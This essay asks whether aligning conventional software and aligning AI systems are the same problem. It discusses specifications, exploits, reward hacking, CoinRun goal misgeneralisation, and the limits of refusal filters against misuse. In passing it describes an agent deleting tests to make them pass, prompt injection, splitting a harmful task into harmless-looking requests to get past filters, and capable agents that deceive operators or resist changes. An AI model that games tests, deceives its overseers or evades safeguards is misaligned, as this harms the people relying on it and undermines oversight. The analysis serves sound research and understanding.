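# Aligning a computer and aligning an AI system: whether they are the same problem

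## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or in keeping with people's interests. The name dates from about 2014, but programmers have tried to make computers do what people want for as long as there have been computers, and much of software engineering serves that end. If the two efforts face the same problem, the methods developed for computers should carry over to AI systems with some adjustment. Otherwise, people who rely on those methods may overlook failures that ordinary computers never had.

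In a well-known comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that building an AI model nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their reason is that a model lacks the context that separates a bad use from a good one. The comparison assumes that a model, like a computer, is useful for almost anything, so that harmless and harmful work draw on the same abilities. It also assumes that the harm begins with a person who has a bad purpose and uses the machine to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly say that the essay is mainly about misuse, and that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and "reward hacking" (a system scoring well on its measure of success without doing the intended task), which they consider different matters. A model could therefore resemble a computer with regard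 to misuse but differ from one in some other respect.

### Computers, programs, models and agents

A general-purpose computer, such as a laptop, can carry out any computation that someone writes a program for, within the limits of its memory and time. The same hardware can run a payroll, a game or a virus, and nothing in its construction favours useful programs over harmful ones. A program is a list of instructions in a formal language that fixes what the machine does at each step. A programmer who wants a till to add sales tax writes an explicit rule that multiplies the price by the tax rate and adds the result to the bill. If the bill is wrong, someone can read the instructions, find the faulty line and change it, though in a large program the search may take weeks.

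A learned model has no such line because its behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training process sets using data. In rough outline, engineers building a language model write a long sequence of arithmetic operations with the weights as adjustable numbers, and a score for how well the output predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next fragment, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

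AI systems develop abilities during training that nobody programmed. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher on AI risk, gives the example of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. A user could type a short list of fruit with their French names, end it with "Apple" and an arrow, and expect the model to continue with "Pomme". No engineer had written a rule for translating fruit. An engineer who dislikes one of the model's answers also cannot look up the rule that produced it. The usual remedies are more training, different instructions in the input, or a filter on the output.

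The contrast needs two qualifications. A learned model runs on a general-purpose computer, by means of a program that people did write. That program multiplies and adds numbers, and a person who reads it learns almost nothing about what the model will answer. People also write the score that guides training, which specialists call the objective function. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes from this that an AI system has no inherent values, because its "values" are objective functions that people have programmed. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* takes the opposite line: developers do not program a system's goals, they teach by trial and error, much as an owner trains a dog with treats. Part of this disagreement disappears once the score and the result of training are kept apart. Engineers choose the score. What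 the trained model does in a situation unlike its training data is a further fact, and no one chose it line by line. (Whether it amounts to the model having a goal is a separate dispute.)

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to achieve some outcome. Most of the agents discussed here are learned models with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task. The model produces a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and the program executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. Ordinary programs also take many steps, but programmers have specified those steps in advance, at least as rules. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, a term that LaCroix and others borrow from economics.

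### Aligned with what?

"Alignment" is harder to define because the word is incomplete on its own. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, start from the observation that alignment is a binary relation. Calling a system "aligned" without saying to what is like calling a town "nearer" without saying nearer to what. Anyone who speaks of AI alignment therefore needs to say what is being aligned and what properties it must satisfy.

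The second question is often the awkward one, because the target may include conflicting wishes. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum essay, illustrates this with Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The behaviour was plainly misaligned with the reporter's presumed wish to stay married, but it served his wish for a striking story. Microsoft's wishes may have conflicted too, with one part of the company wanting the attention and another dreading the bad press. The example is partly playful, and the essay does not claim that Sydney understood any of this. But it shows that the same conversation can count as aligned or misaligned depending on a target the speaker has not stated. LaCroix, who approaches the subject through governance, similarly concludes that the useful question is whether a system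 is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it.

Jha and colleagues find three concepts in the research literature, which differ in the object as well as the target. The last column of the table shows whether each concept applies at all to a plain computer, a question they do not ask.

| Concept | What is aligned | To what | Applies to a plain computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | Yes |
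| Social judiciousness | The deployed system in its real setting | Some outside moral or social standard | Yes, in part |
| Takeover avoidance | What a highly capable future system optimises for | Targets that do not involve a takeover | No, though some programs come closer |

Task reliability means that a system does what people want it to do, and any shortfall from the most competent output counts as misalignment. By this standard, a language model that invents facts is misaligned, and so is a tax program with a wrong rate in it or a processor that returns wrong quotients. People would have called the processor "faulty" rather than "misaligned", but it falls short in the same way. A bare computer, however, has no task until someone loads a program. The hardware only has to execute instructions correctly, and the developers' intentions become relevant once there is software.

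A system is misaligned in the sense of social judiciousness if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, in the contexts where people deploy it. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers wished may still fail if it leaves its users addicted or polarised. Jha and colleagues separate two sources of such harm. The first is powerful or malicious people, who may use a system for their own ends. They can do this with an ordinary computer too, as when a government compiles a blacklist with a database. The second is biased or unrepresentative training data. An unfair rule in a conventional program has to be written by someone, whereas a model can absorb a bias that none of its makers noticed.

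Takeover avoidance does not apply to a plain computer. The worry is that a very capable future system will optimise for some state of the world that people do not want, and will have reason to hide this until nobody can interfere. A computer by itself does not optimise for anything, though some programs do. A route planner searches for the shortest path, and a chess program searches for a winning position. But their programmers specified the goal of the search, and the search stays within a map or a board. The concept applies only to a system whose target may differ from the one its makers specified and whose actions affect the world.

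The three concepts can also conflict. Suppose a developer finds a way to make a model invent fewer facts. This improves task reliability, and probably social judiciousness, since the model will spread less misinformation. A researcher who worries about takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation is better able to deceive the people who test it. They disagree because they expect different kinds of harm. Better performance reduces harms that come from incompetence but worsens those that come from competence directed at the wrong thing. Both kinds occur in ordinary computing, but there the misdirected competence has normally belonged to a human.

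### How the word changed its meaning

The history of the term explains some of the confusion. According to the forum discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, "value alignment" appeared as early as 2002, in a conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter that had collected only 18 citations. Current usage goes back to 2014. That December, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the risks of very advanced AI, published a research agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reserved the word "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". By that definition, no computer or AI system of the time could be aligned or misaligned.

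It is uncertain who suggested the word "alignment". In the thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one contributor recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed it to MIRI in 2014. Another asked Russell at an event and reports that he denied coining it. Russell did use the word more broadly than MIRI. In remarks reprinted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he said that people would have to solve the value alignment problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate among humans. An essay on the website Edge gave domestic robots and self-driving cars as examples. The common account, that alignment at first concerned only the far future, is thus mostly right but slightly oversimplified. Taylor et al. (2016) wrote about "aligning advanced ML systems", where ML stands for machine learning, and Jha and colleagues date the fixed phrase "AI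 alignment" to about the same time.

Language models then gave the word "alignment" an everyday use. GPT-3 could perform many tasks but did not follow instructions, because it had been trained only to predict text. Further training, which researchers called alignment, turned it into a product that people could use without special skill. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Jha and colleagues quote, described models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs as "not aligned with their users". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* objects that this usage merges getting a model to do what people want with getting it to want to do what people want. On the older usage, failing at a task simply for lack of ability is not a failure of alignment. The objection is right about the history, but it assumes that "want" is the right word for a model, which is part of what the two camps dispute.

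### Alignment, safety and security

In *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, Stamos (2026) defines alignment as ensuring that systems pursue the goals their designers intend, security as protecting systems from attack, and safety as the umbrella term for all efforts to prevent harm from AI. This report uses the terms much as he does, except that a system may be aligned to any stated target, including its designers' goals.

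If a programmer asks an agent to make a failing set of software tests pass and it deletes the tests, that is a failure of alignment with the programmer's intention. Nobody attacked the system, and perhaps nobody came to harm. Security means upholding a stated policy against someone trying to break it. It fails when a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions and an agent that reads the mailbox carries them out, an attack known as prompt injection. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm in a stated setting, whatever the cause. One of Stamos's examples is a self-driving Waymo car that hits a pedestrian. This is a safety failure whether the cause was a worn sensor, a gap in the training data or a hacker.

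Alignment and safety do not always occur together. A model that drafts the letter a fraudster asks for is aligned with its user but harmful to other people. A badly misaligned model confined to a test machine may be safe. Conventional computing has long had its own versions of safety and security. For example, medical devices must not deliver the wrong dose, and passwords must keep strangers out. It had no separate word for alignment, perhaps because it didn't need one, or perhaps only because "correctness" already covered the idea.

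### Possible answers, and a way to test them

One view is that aligning a computer and aligning an AI system are the same problem. On this view, alignment is the long-standing task of getting machines to do what people want, and learned models are a difficult new kind of software. Task reliability and misuse both fit this view well.

Another answer is that they are two different problems. Soares and Fallenstein give the classic argument for this view. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a sufficiently capable agent would by default have incentives to acquire them, to deceive its operators and to resist changes to its design. A spreadsheet has no such incentives, even if it contains many errors. The argument applies only if there are agents of this kind, and its strength depends on how closely trained models come to resemble them.

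The remaining answer is that "alignment" covers several problems, some of which computers share. In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute that drew on internal writings by Jha, Grietzer (2024) lists six things that people call "the alignment problem", including solving problems as specified, making a system's reasoning intelligible, protecting human agency and avoiding takeover. Any software engineer is familiar with the first of these but not the last. One objection is that the distinctions make little practical difference because the same work serves several ends. Jha and colleagues concede part of this, noting that filtering harmful material out of training data, for instance, may help with both social harms and takeover with little loss of performance. They reply that the conflict over invented facts remains, and that anyone who claims these ends are generally compatible has yet to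 argue for it.

Examining each kind of failure is more productive than choosing among these answers in the abstract. For each kind, we can state the object, the target and the source of the failure, for a computer and for an AI system, and then compare the two. The two questions of Jha and colleagues supply the object and the target. We also need the source because failures with the same object and target can still call for different remedies.

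Suppose a company's agent sends a confidential file to an outsider. Whatever the cause, the object is the agent and the target is the company's policy. A bug in the program around the model may have attached the wrong file, or an employee may have told the agent to send it. Both cases have exact counterparts on any office computer, and the remedies are familiar. The outsider may instead have planted an instruction in a document that the agent read. This resembles older attacks on software, though how closely is debatable. The two sides disagree mainly about a fourth possibility, that nobody asked for the file to be sent, the code around the model worked as written, and the model sent it because that was a quick way to finish some other task.

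## Doing what was said and doing what was meant

People who regard AI alignment as an old computing problem can point out that computers have always followed their instructions, whether or not those instructions matched what people meant. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a line that writers on AI still quote. In his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsellable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he notices the mistake. A machine that learns strategy from war games may find a policy that wins on points but ruins the country, if the rules for winning the game do not match what people want for their country.

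The short quotation omits Wiener's condition that the machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene in time. The owner of a slower factory would notice the first unsold bottles and change the setting. A wrong purpose is most dangerous where people cannot correct it. Programmers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make computers guess what their users meant.

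### The "Do What I Mean" command

According to Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983), Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), an error-correction facility, in 1968. It worked inside Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers favoured. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a columnist recalls that typing the DWIM command after errors on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, a computer designed for that language, worked surprisingly often. The columnist calls it a "microcosm" of AI alignment.

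The quality of the comparison depends on what DWIM could correct. *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of the Interlisp manual, describes how it worked. When a program stopped at a name that Lisp did not recognise, DWIM compared the name with a list of likely words and substituted the closest, provided it was close enough. If two words tied for closest, as CONS and COND do for CONZ, DWIM made no substitution. In the chapter's example, a user defines a factorial function, misspells two names, and types 8 and 9 instead of brackets by not holding down the shift key. DWIM makes five repairs while the function runs, and the user gets the right answer, 6, for the factorial of 3.

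According to the manual, another programmer could correct errors of this kind "without any information about the purpose of the program". This is a severe limit. If the user had typed the name for addition where multiplication belonged, Lisp would have recognised the name and raised no error, so DWIM would never have started and the function would have returned a wrong number. A present-day language model would probably flag the addition because its training data contain many factorial functions, so learned models have made the old problem easier in this respect.

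DWIM could also guess wrong. Its developers played this down in *Automatic Error Correction*, arguing that the program had already stopped with an error, so a user could undo a bad repair and be no worse off. In a footnote they allowed for one exception, a repair that set off a destructive operation, but reported no such incident so far. The *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, describes one. According to the entry, a programmer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto typed a command to delete his backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. He had none, so DWIM interpreted the command as applying to all files and deleted about half a dozen before he could stop it. The story is folklore and may be exaggerated, but it shows that users, like Wiener's factory owner, were safe only while they could still reverse what the machine had done.

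### Verification and validation

Engineers who cannot rely on a machine to guess what they mean can write a specification. They then have to check whether the program meets the specification (verification) and, separately, whether a program that met it would serve the people who wanted it (validation).

A program can pass verification and still be useless. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, meaning that no item is larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list provably satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbouring items that could be out of order. If the specification also requires as many items in the output as in the input, the program can still return a row of zeros. The specification needs to require that every value occur in the output exactly as often as in the input.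 The input 3, 1, 3 then has only one permissible output, 1, 3, 3.

The missing clause comes from knowing what sorting is for, and verification would never have produced it. Even the complete specification can be wrong for its purpose. For example, a program that perfectly sorts patients by arrival time is no use to a clinic that wants to see urgent patients first.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives a similar example in *The Limits of Correctness*. A specification asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer proves that a program meets it, runs the program on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1 as an answer, the next version may return −1 and −14. Smith objects to calling such proofs "correctness" proofs, because a specification is a formal text much like the program, and often as complicated and full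 of mistakes. A proof therefore establishes only "relative consistency" between two descriptions.

Smith's larger argument is that the program and the specification both depend on a simplified picture of the world, and a proof covers only how the program relates to that picture. He argued that nobody had a theory of how the picture relates to the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, because the people who wrote the specification would have forgotten the moon too. Simulations have the same limit, since their designers build them from the same picture. Smith thought that programs earn trust mainly through long use in their real setting,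 and pointed out that a missile-defence system would hopefully never get such a trial.

John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, had put the opposite emphasis in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a paper he filed again that year. He argued that a program is a mathematical object, so trying it on examples to see whether it meets its specification is like checking a theorem by substituting numbers. The two positions are compatible, because McCarthy starts from the specification and Smith asks where it came from. Nancy Leveson, a prominent specialist, sides with Smith on which matters more for safety. In a column quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

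Validation also needs an intention to check against, and it may be unclear whose intention to use. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician writes a program that tells two volts from four on an incoming wire. The program may match the technician's intention exactly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that "intention" can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Unless people settle beforehand which of these counts, they can describe almost any bad result as "unintended" afterwards. Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what the person could have known at the time.

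### Exploits and the intended machine

Thomas Dullien's security paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* explains how a computer comes to do something its programmers never wanted. A programmer wants a particular machine, such as one that stores passwords, but has only a general-purpose computer, and so writes software that makes the computer imitate that machine. Dullien calls the imitated machine the intended finite-state machine. It has a limited number of possible conditions, or states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. Usually nobody has written all this down, but Dullien argues that without some notion of the intended machine, nobody could even define a flaw in the software.

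The real computer has many more states than the intended machine, and Dullien sorts them into three sets:

- Sane states each represent some state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states are steps between sane states, and they lead to the intended next state whatever input arrives in the meantime.
- Weird states are all the rest, and they mean nothing in terms of the intended machine.

A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The software then keeps applying its usual operations to data they weren't designed to handle, and each new input changes the data further. An attacker who chooses the inputs carefully is in effect programming an accidental computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program that runs on the weird machine and breaks a security rule of the intended machine. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019)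 restates these definitions in terms of compilation, the translation of a program into a form that a given machine can execute.

Dullien's worked example is a small server. A user sends a password and a secret, and the server stores the pair. When anyone later sends that password, the server returns the secret and deletes the pair. The security rule is that an attacker can do no better than guess among 2³² possible values. Dullien then lets the attacker flip a single bit in the server's main memory at any moment.

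In one version of the server, each record occupies three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and a pointer to another record. The attacker stores a few records in front of the victim's and flips a bit so that one pointer leads one cell too far. The server now reads the cells in the wrong roles, treating one of the attacker's own secrets as a password and the victim's password as a pointer. When the attacker submits that secret as a password, the server clears the misread record and overwrites the victim's password with a bookkeeping number that the attacker can predict. The attacker then submits that number and receives the victim's secret. Another version of the server keeps its pairs in a plain array without pointers, and Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker no significant advantage there. The intended machine is the same in both versions, so nobody could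 have determined from its specification alone which version was safe.

This account fits the program that runs a learned model, which may have memory errors like any other software. It fits the model's behaviour less well. The program can remain in sane states throughout, with every multiplication correct, while the model gives an answer nobody wanted. Prompt injection, for instance, can work without corrupting memory. One could imagine an intended machine at a higher level, such as one that always answers truthfully, but engineers have no list of the numerical states of the network that would represent it.

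### Reward hacking, and a correct objective that fails

People can get a learned model's training objective wrong in much the same way as they can get a conventional program's specification wrong. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that was rewarded for speed and penalised whenever the front bumper hit something. The Roomba ended up always driving backward, which is an example of reward hacking. Großmann treats reward models, preference data and written principles as proxies, or imperfect stand-ins for what people want. He cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a proxy more strongly at first improved performance on a better measure and then reduced it.

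The Roomba has the same fault as the sorting program that returns an empty list. Its behaviour satisfies a requirement that lacks a clause, for example a penalty for collisions at the back. But a human programmer given the faulty sorting specification would almost certainly write a proper sorting program anyway, because programmers know what sorting is for. A training process keeps whatever behaviour scores well, so gaps that people would have filled without noticing can determine the result. A more thorough search is more likely to find those gaps.

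A model can also go wrong when the objective is right. In another of the column's anecdotes, a researcher investigated an image classifier whose results were suspiciously good. It was sorting the images by how long each file took to open, because the classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times. Nothing suggests that the labels were wrong, but the data allowed another way of getting the right answers. If someone had moved all the files into one database, the classifier would presumably have lost its ability entirely. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the system keeps its ability in the new setting but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

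### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents trained by reward (reinforcement learning) cope with levels they have not met in training. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and collecting the coin brings the only reward. The software can generate as many levels as the experimenters want.

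In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested it with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers counted this separately from capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck on the way.

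The designers' reward was correct. It gave the agent 1 for getting the coin. On the training levels, a reward of 1 for first reaching the wall at the right-hand end would have come at the same time. Training changes the weights only in response to the rewards the agent receives, so it could not favour the coin over the wall. If the designers had rewarded reaching the wall, they would have ended up with practically the same agent. Which aim a network picks up must then depend on something else, presumably on which is easier to learn, and running to the right is easier than recognising a coin.

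For *CoinRun* (2023), researchers repeated the training with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. An agent trained with the researchers' own method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation.

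The agent kept its skill on the new levels but did not pursue the coin, and it may never have been pursuing the coin in training. This holds whether or not "goal" is the right word for what the agent learned. The word is open to doubt because an agent that keeps jumping against a wall it has already reached looks more like one with a habit of moving right than one that wants to be at the wall.

Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found the same failure and a simple remedy, which was to vary the position of the coin during training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins in the rest of the level when tested. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. Nobody has a list of all the features that happen to occur together in a language model's training text, which can cover much of the internet. Großmann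 still counts goal misgeneralisation among the unsolved problems in 2026, although his support for this is the work of Di Langosco and colleagues and a 2024 review. An experiment with a small game-playing network shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is in large language models.

### One family of failures, or a new one?

The table compares the five kinds of failure. "Intention" in it means whatever the people concerned had settled on beforehand.

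| Failure | What departs | From what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The program | The specification | A till with the wrong tax rate in its code |
| Wrong specification | The specification | The intention | A sorting program that may return an empty list |
| Exploit | The state of the running computer | The states of the intended machine | The password server after one flipped bit |
| Reward hacking | The reward, and so the behaviour that earns it | The intention | A vacuum cleaner that drives backward |
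| Misgeneralised goal | What the model learned | A correct reward, once the setting changes | An agent that runs past the coin |

There is a good case that these failures are of one kind. In each, the machine did something other than what people wanted, in most cases because people conveyed their wishes incompletely. The CoinRun training levels can be seen as a specification by example that lacks the clause "wherever the coin is". Shah and colleagues supplied that clause by moving the coin, and the failure disappeared, much as a sorting program stops returning an empty list once its specification mentions the input. Testing under varied conditions, which exposed the fault, is also ordinary engineering practice.

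The similarity between the two problems can also hide differences that affect how to fix them. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) applies the vocabulary of alignment to MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor and led to two fatal crashes. The paper lists goal misgeneralisation among the software's failings, but also describes MCAS as a static, rule-based system. Such a system has no learned goal that could misgeneralise. Its designers specified it wrongly by relying on one sensor and making no allowance for how long pilots take to respond, and engineers could have found these errors by reading the design.

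The argument that goal misgeneralisation is new starts from this point. For the other failures in the table, people can look for the fault in code, a specification or a reward that somebody wrote. (Undecidability limits what they can establish about a program from its text, but they can still read the text.) In CoinRun, the reward was right and the agent did well on the training levels, and the wrong aim existed only in the agent's weights. Programmers usually resolve gaps in a specification sensibly and record their choices in code, but when training data leave a choice open, the training process settles it in weights that nobody can easily read. Wiener's warning does not quite cover this case, because the designers put in the purpose they desired and the agent still learned another.

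Wiener had nevertheless described something close to it. The checkers programs of his day learned from past games how much weight to give to various factors, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. But they were clumsy in the endgame because they kept to the same strategy when few pieces were left, although getting into position then matters more than direct attack. What they had learned as a stand-in for winning stopped working when conditions changed. So the effect is new only compared with programs that do not learn. The larger change since 1960 is in how people find out what a program has learned. The checkers programmers had chosen the factors themselves and left only the weights to learning, so they could print out the weights and see how much each factor counted, whereas Di Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out what their program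 had learned.

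## Whether a general-purpose machine can be kept from bad uses

In a case of misuse, the machine works properly and does exactly what its user wants, but this harms someone else. Computers and AI models are most alike in this respect. Long before anyone tried to stop language models from answering certain questions, companies and governments tried to stop computers from running certain programs, and critics argued that this was impossible.

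### Computers that refuse to run some programs

In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk to a hackers' congress, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that nobody can make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones. He compared two kinds of restriction. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but nobody proposes to regulate wheels, because nobody can make one that works only for honest people. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is more reasonable, since a car without one is still a car. Lawmakers tend to think of programs as features, like the phone in the car, so "a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds like a modest request. But a manufacturer can't leave out spreadsheets the way it can leave out a phone, because all programs, wanted and unwanted, are made of the same small set of basic operations that the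 processor carries out.

A manufacturer who wants to block some programs therefore has to add something. Doctorow described the resulting "appliance" as a complete computer with extra software that restricts which programs may run and stops the owner from overriding the restrictions. Such software often has to be hidden from the owner too. Sony, for example, shipped 6 million music CDs with software that secretly installed itself, shut down programs that tried to read the sound files, and hid its presence. Doctorow predicted that every attempt to control PCs would lead to software of this kind, and that every attempt to control the internet would lead to surveillance and censorship. He didn't deny that some programs do harm, and his abstract for the talk, reprinted in *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, calls for ways to reduce that harm "without recourse to spyware".

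Doctorow was right that a manufacturer cannot remove one ability from a general-purpose processor and leave the rest. But his claim that bans would be "wholly ineffective" was too strong, because phones and games consoles that run only approved programs are common, and most owners never try to bypass the restrictions.

Doctorow also assumed that the computer would be in its owner's hands. An early reply on the website of EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group he had once helped to direct, was that storage and heavy processing were moving to companies' data centres ("the cloud"). Most people now use the leading AI models this way, sending text to the developer's machines and receiving text back, so the developer can refuse a request without installing anything on anyone's computer. Doctorow's argument applies more directly to open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run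 them without any filter the developer supplied.

### The argument from missing context

The argument of Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is not a model property* does not depend on who owns the machine. It has three steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model does not see that context.
3. A model that decides without the context will therefore refuse too many harmless requests, allow too many harmful ones, or both.

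They conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. Their own small tests found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. The text may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the person requesting the email does not show the model. A model could therefore refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

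Suppose that 10,000 people ask for such an email in the same words, and 100 of them are phishers. A filter that reads only the text cannot tell the two groups apart. If it refuses 90% of the requests, it will on average stop 90 phishers and 8,910 honest users, and if it refuses 10%, it will stop 10 and 990. Whatever share it refuses, an average of 99 in every 100 refusals will affect honest users, the same as if the company refused requests at random.

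Real requests are rarely so uniform. If 40 of the 100 phishers say openly what they are planning, a filter can refuse those 40 without refusing any honest users, though it cannot distinguish the other 60 from honest users. The share of harmful requests that a filter refuses, minus the share of harmless requests it refuses, can be at most the total variation distance between the two groups of texts. This distance is 0 if every text is equally common in both groups, 1 if no text occurs in both, and 0.4 in this example. A better classifier brings the company closer to this limit, but only more information about the users can raise it.

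Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. On disinformation, they cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could give a propagandist accurate news summaries to present in a misleading context.

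The missing context may also be the user's other requests. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines harmful tasks that can be divided into harmless-looking parts. It defines a filter as a function that passes on a text if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for instance with a refusal. Such a filter can ensure that each text is permitted, but it can't control what a user builds from several of them, because each request may come in a separate conversation. The paper mentions an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots, all forbidden to harm people, together poison someone by each taking a step that seems innocent to them. Malicious software can be divided up similarly, since many of its functions also occur in legitimate programs.

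In the worst case they consider, the model follows instructions perfectly and the user has unlimited patience. A filter on outputs then guarantees secrecy only if it permits a single answer. Two possible answers already convey one bit of information, and enough bits make up any text. (They derive a further limit from Rice's theorem, a result about what anyone can decide from the text of a program.)

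Glukhov and colleagues note that a user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who could obtain only single letters from a model would learn nothing, because asking for the right letters requires already knowing the text. The danger therefore has to be assessed case by case. Filters are probably more useful against novices, who need the whole plan, than against experts who lack one or two pieces. The researchers left out methods that examine a model's internal state, though they doubted that such methods could give firm guarantees.

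Narayanan and Kapoor confine their argument mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions within it. Models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but the essay now carries a correction because a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. A developer can be sure a model will refuse such images only if it refuses all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

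### When refusing too much is worth the cost

As corrected, the third step of the argument describes a drawback that a developer may decide to accept. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the harm from granting a harmful one, and *B* the benefit from granting a harmless one. Refusing all the requests does more good than granting them all if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. In the email example, where *p* is 0.01, refusing is better only if a phishing email does more than 99 times as much harm as an honest email does good. The ratio of harm to benefit could be far higher for a step towards a biological weapon, and a company could reasonably refuse to help the public with a whole area of biology.

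*H* should include only harm that the refusal would prevent. If the user can find the same text on the web or ask another model, a refusal achieves little. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. In 2024 they thought that information about pathogens was readily available and that the hard steps were in the laboratory.

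That judgement has become less secure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models states that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and Anthropic puts the model below its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. But if the assessment is right, the marginal risk is no longer negligible, and even an imperfect refusal can prevent some harm.

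A more moderate view than the essay's title is that safety is *sometimes* a property of the model. Some measures work best in the model and others in the product built around it or where people use it, and general rules against measures inside or outside the model are unhelpful. The Knight Columbia paper *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* takes a similar approach. It finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but recommends comparing the strengths and weaknesses of interventions in data, models, applications and policies.

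This view is closer to the essay's than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment work on models is not useless. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes a stronger position. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he argues that talk of "AI safety" treats a component as if it were a whole system, and that people should build safe systems instead of waiting for safe AI.

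### What a model can learn about its user

The comparison with a computer is weakest at the second step, the claim that the model does not see the context. A processor adds two numbers without access to what they stand for, but a language model receives a request in ordinary language and can often work out its purpose. A reader commenting on *AI safety is not a model property* remarks that it is hard to say a model is as smart as a human but unable to discern another human's purpose.

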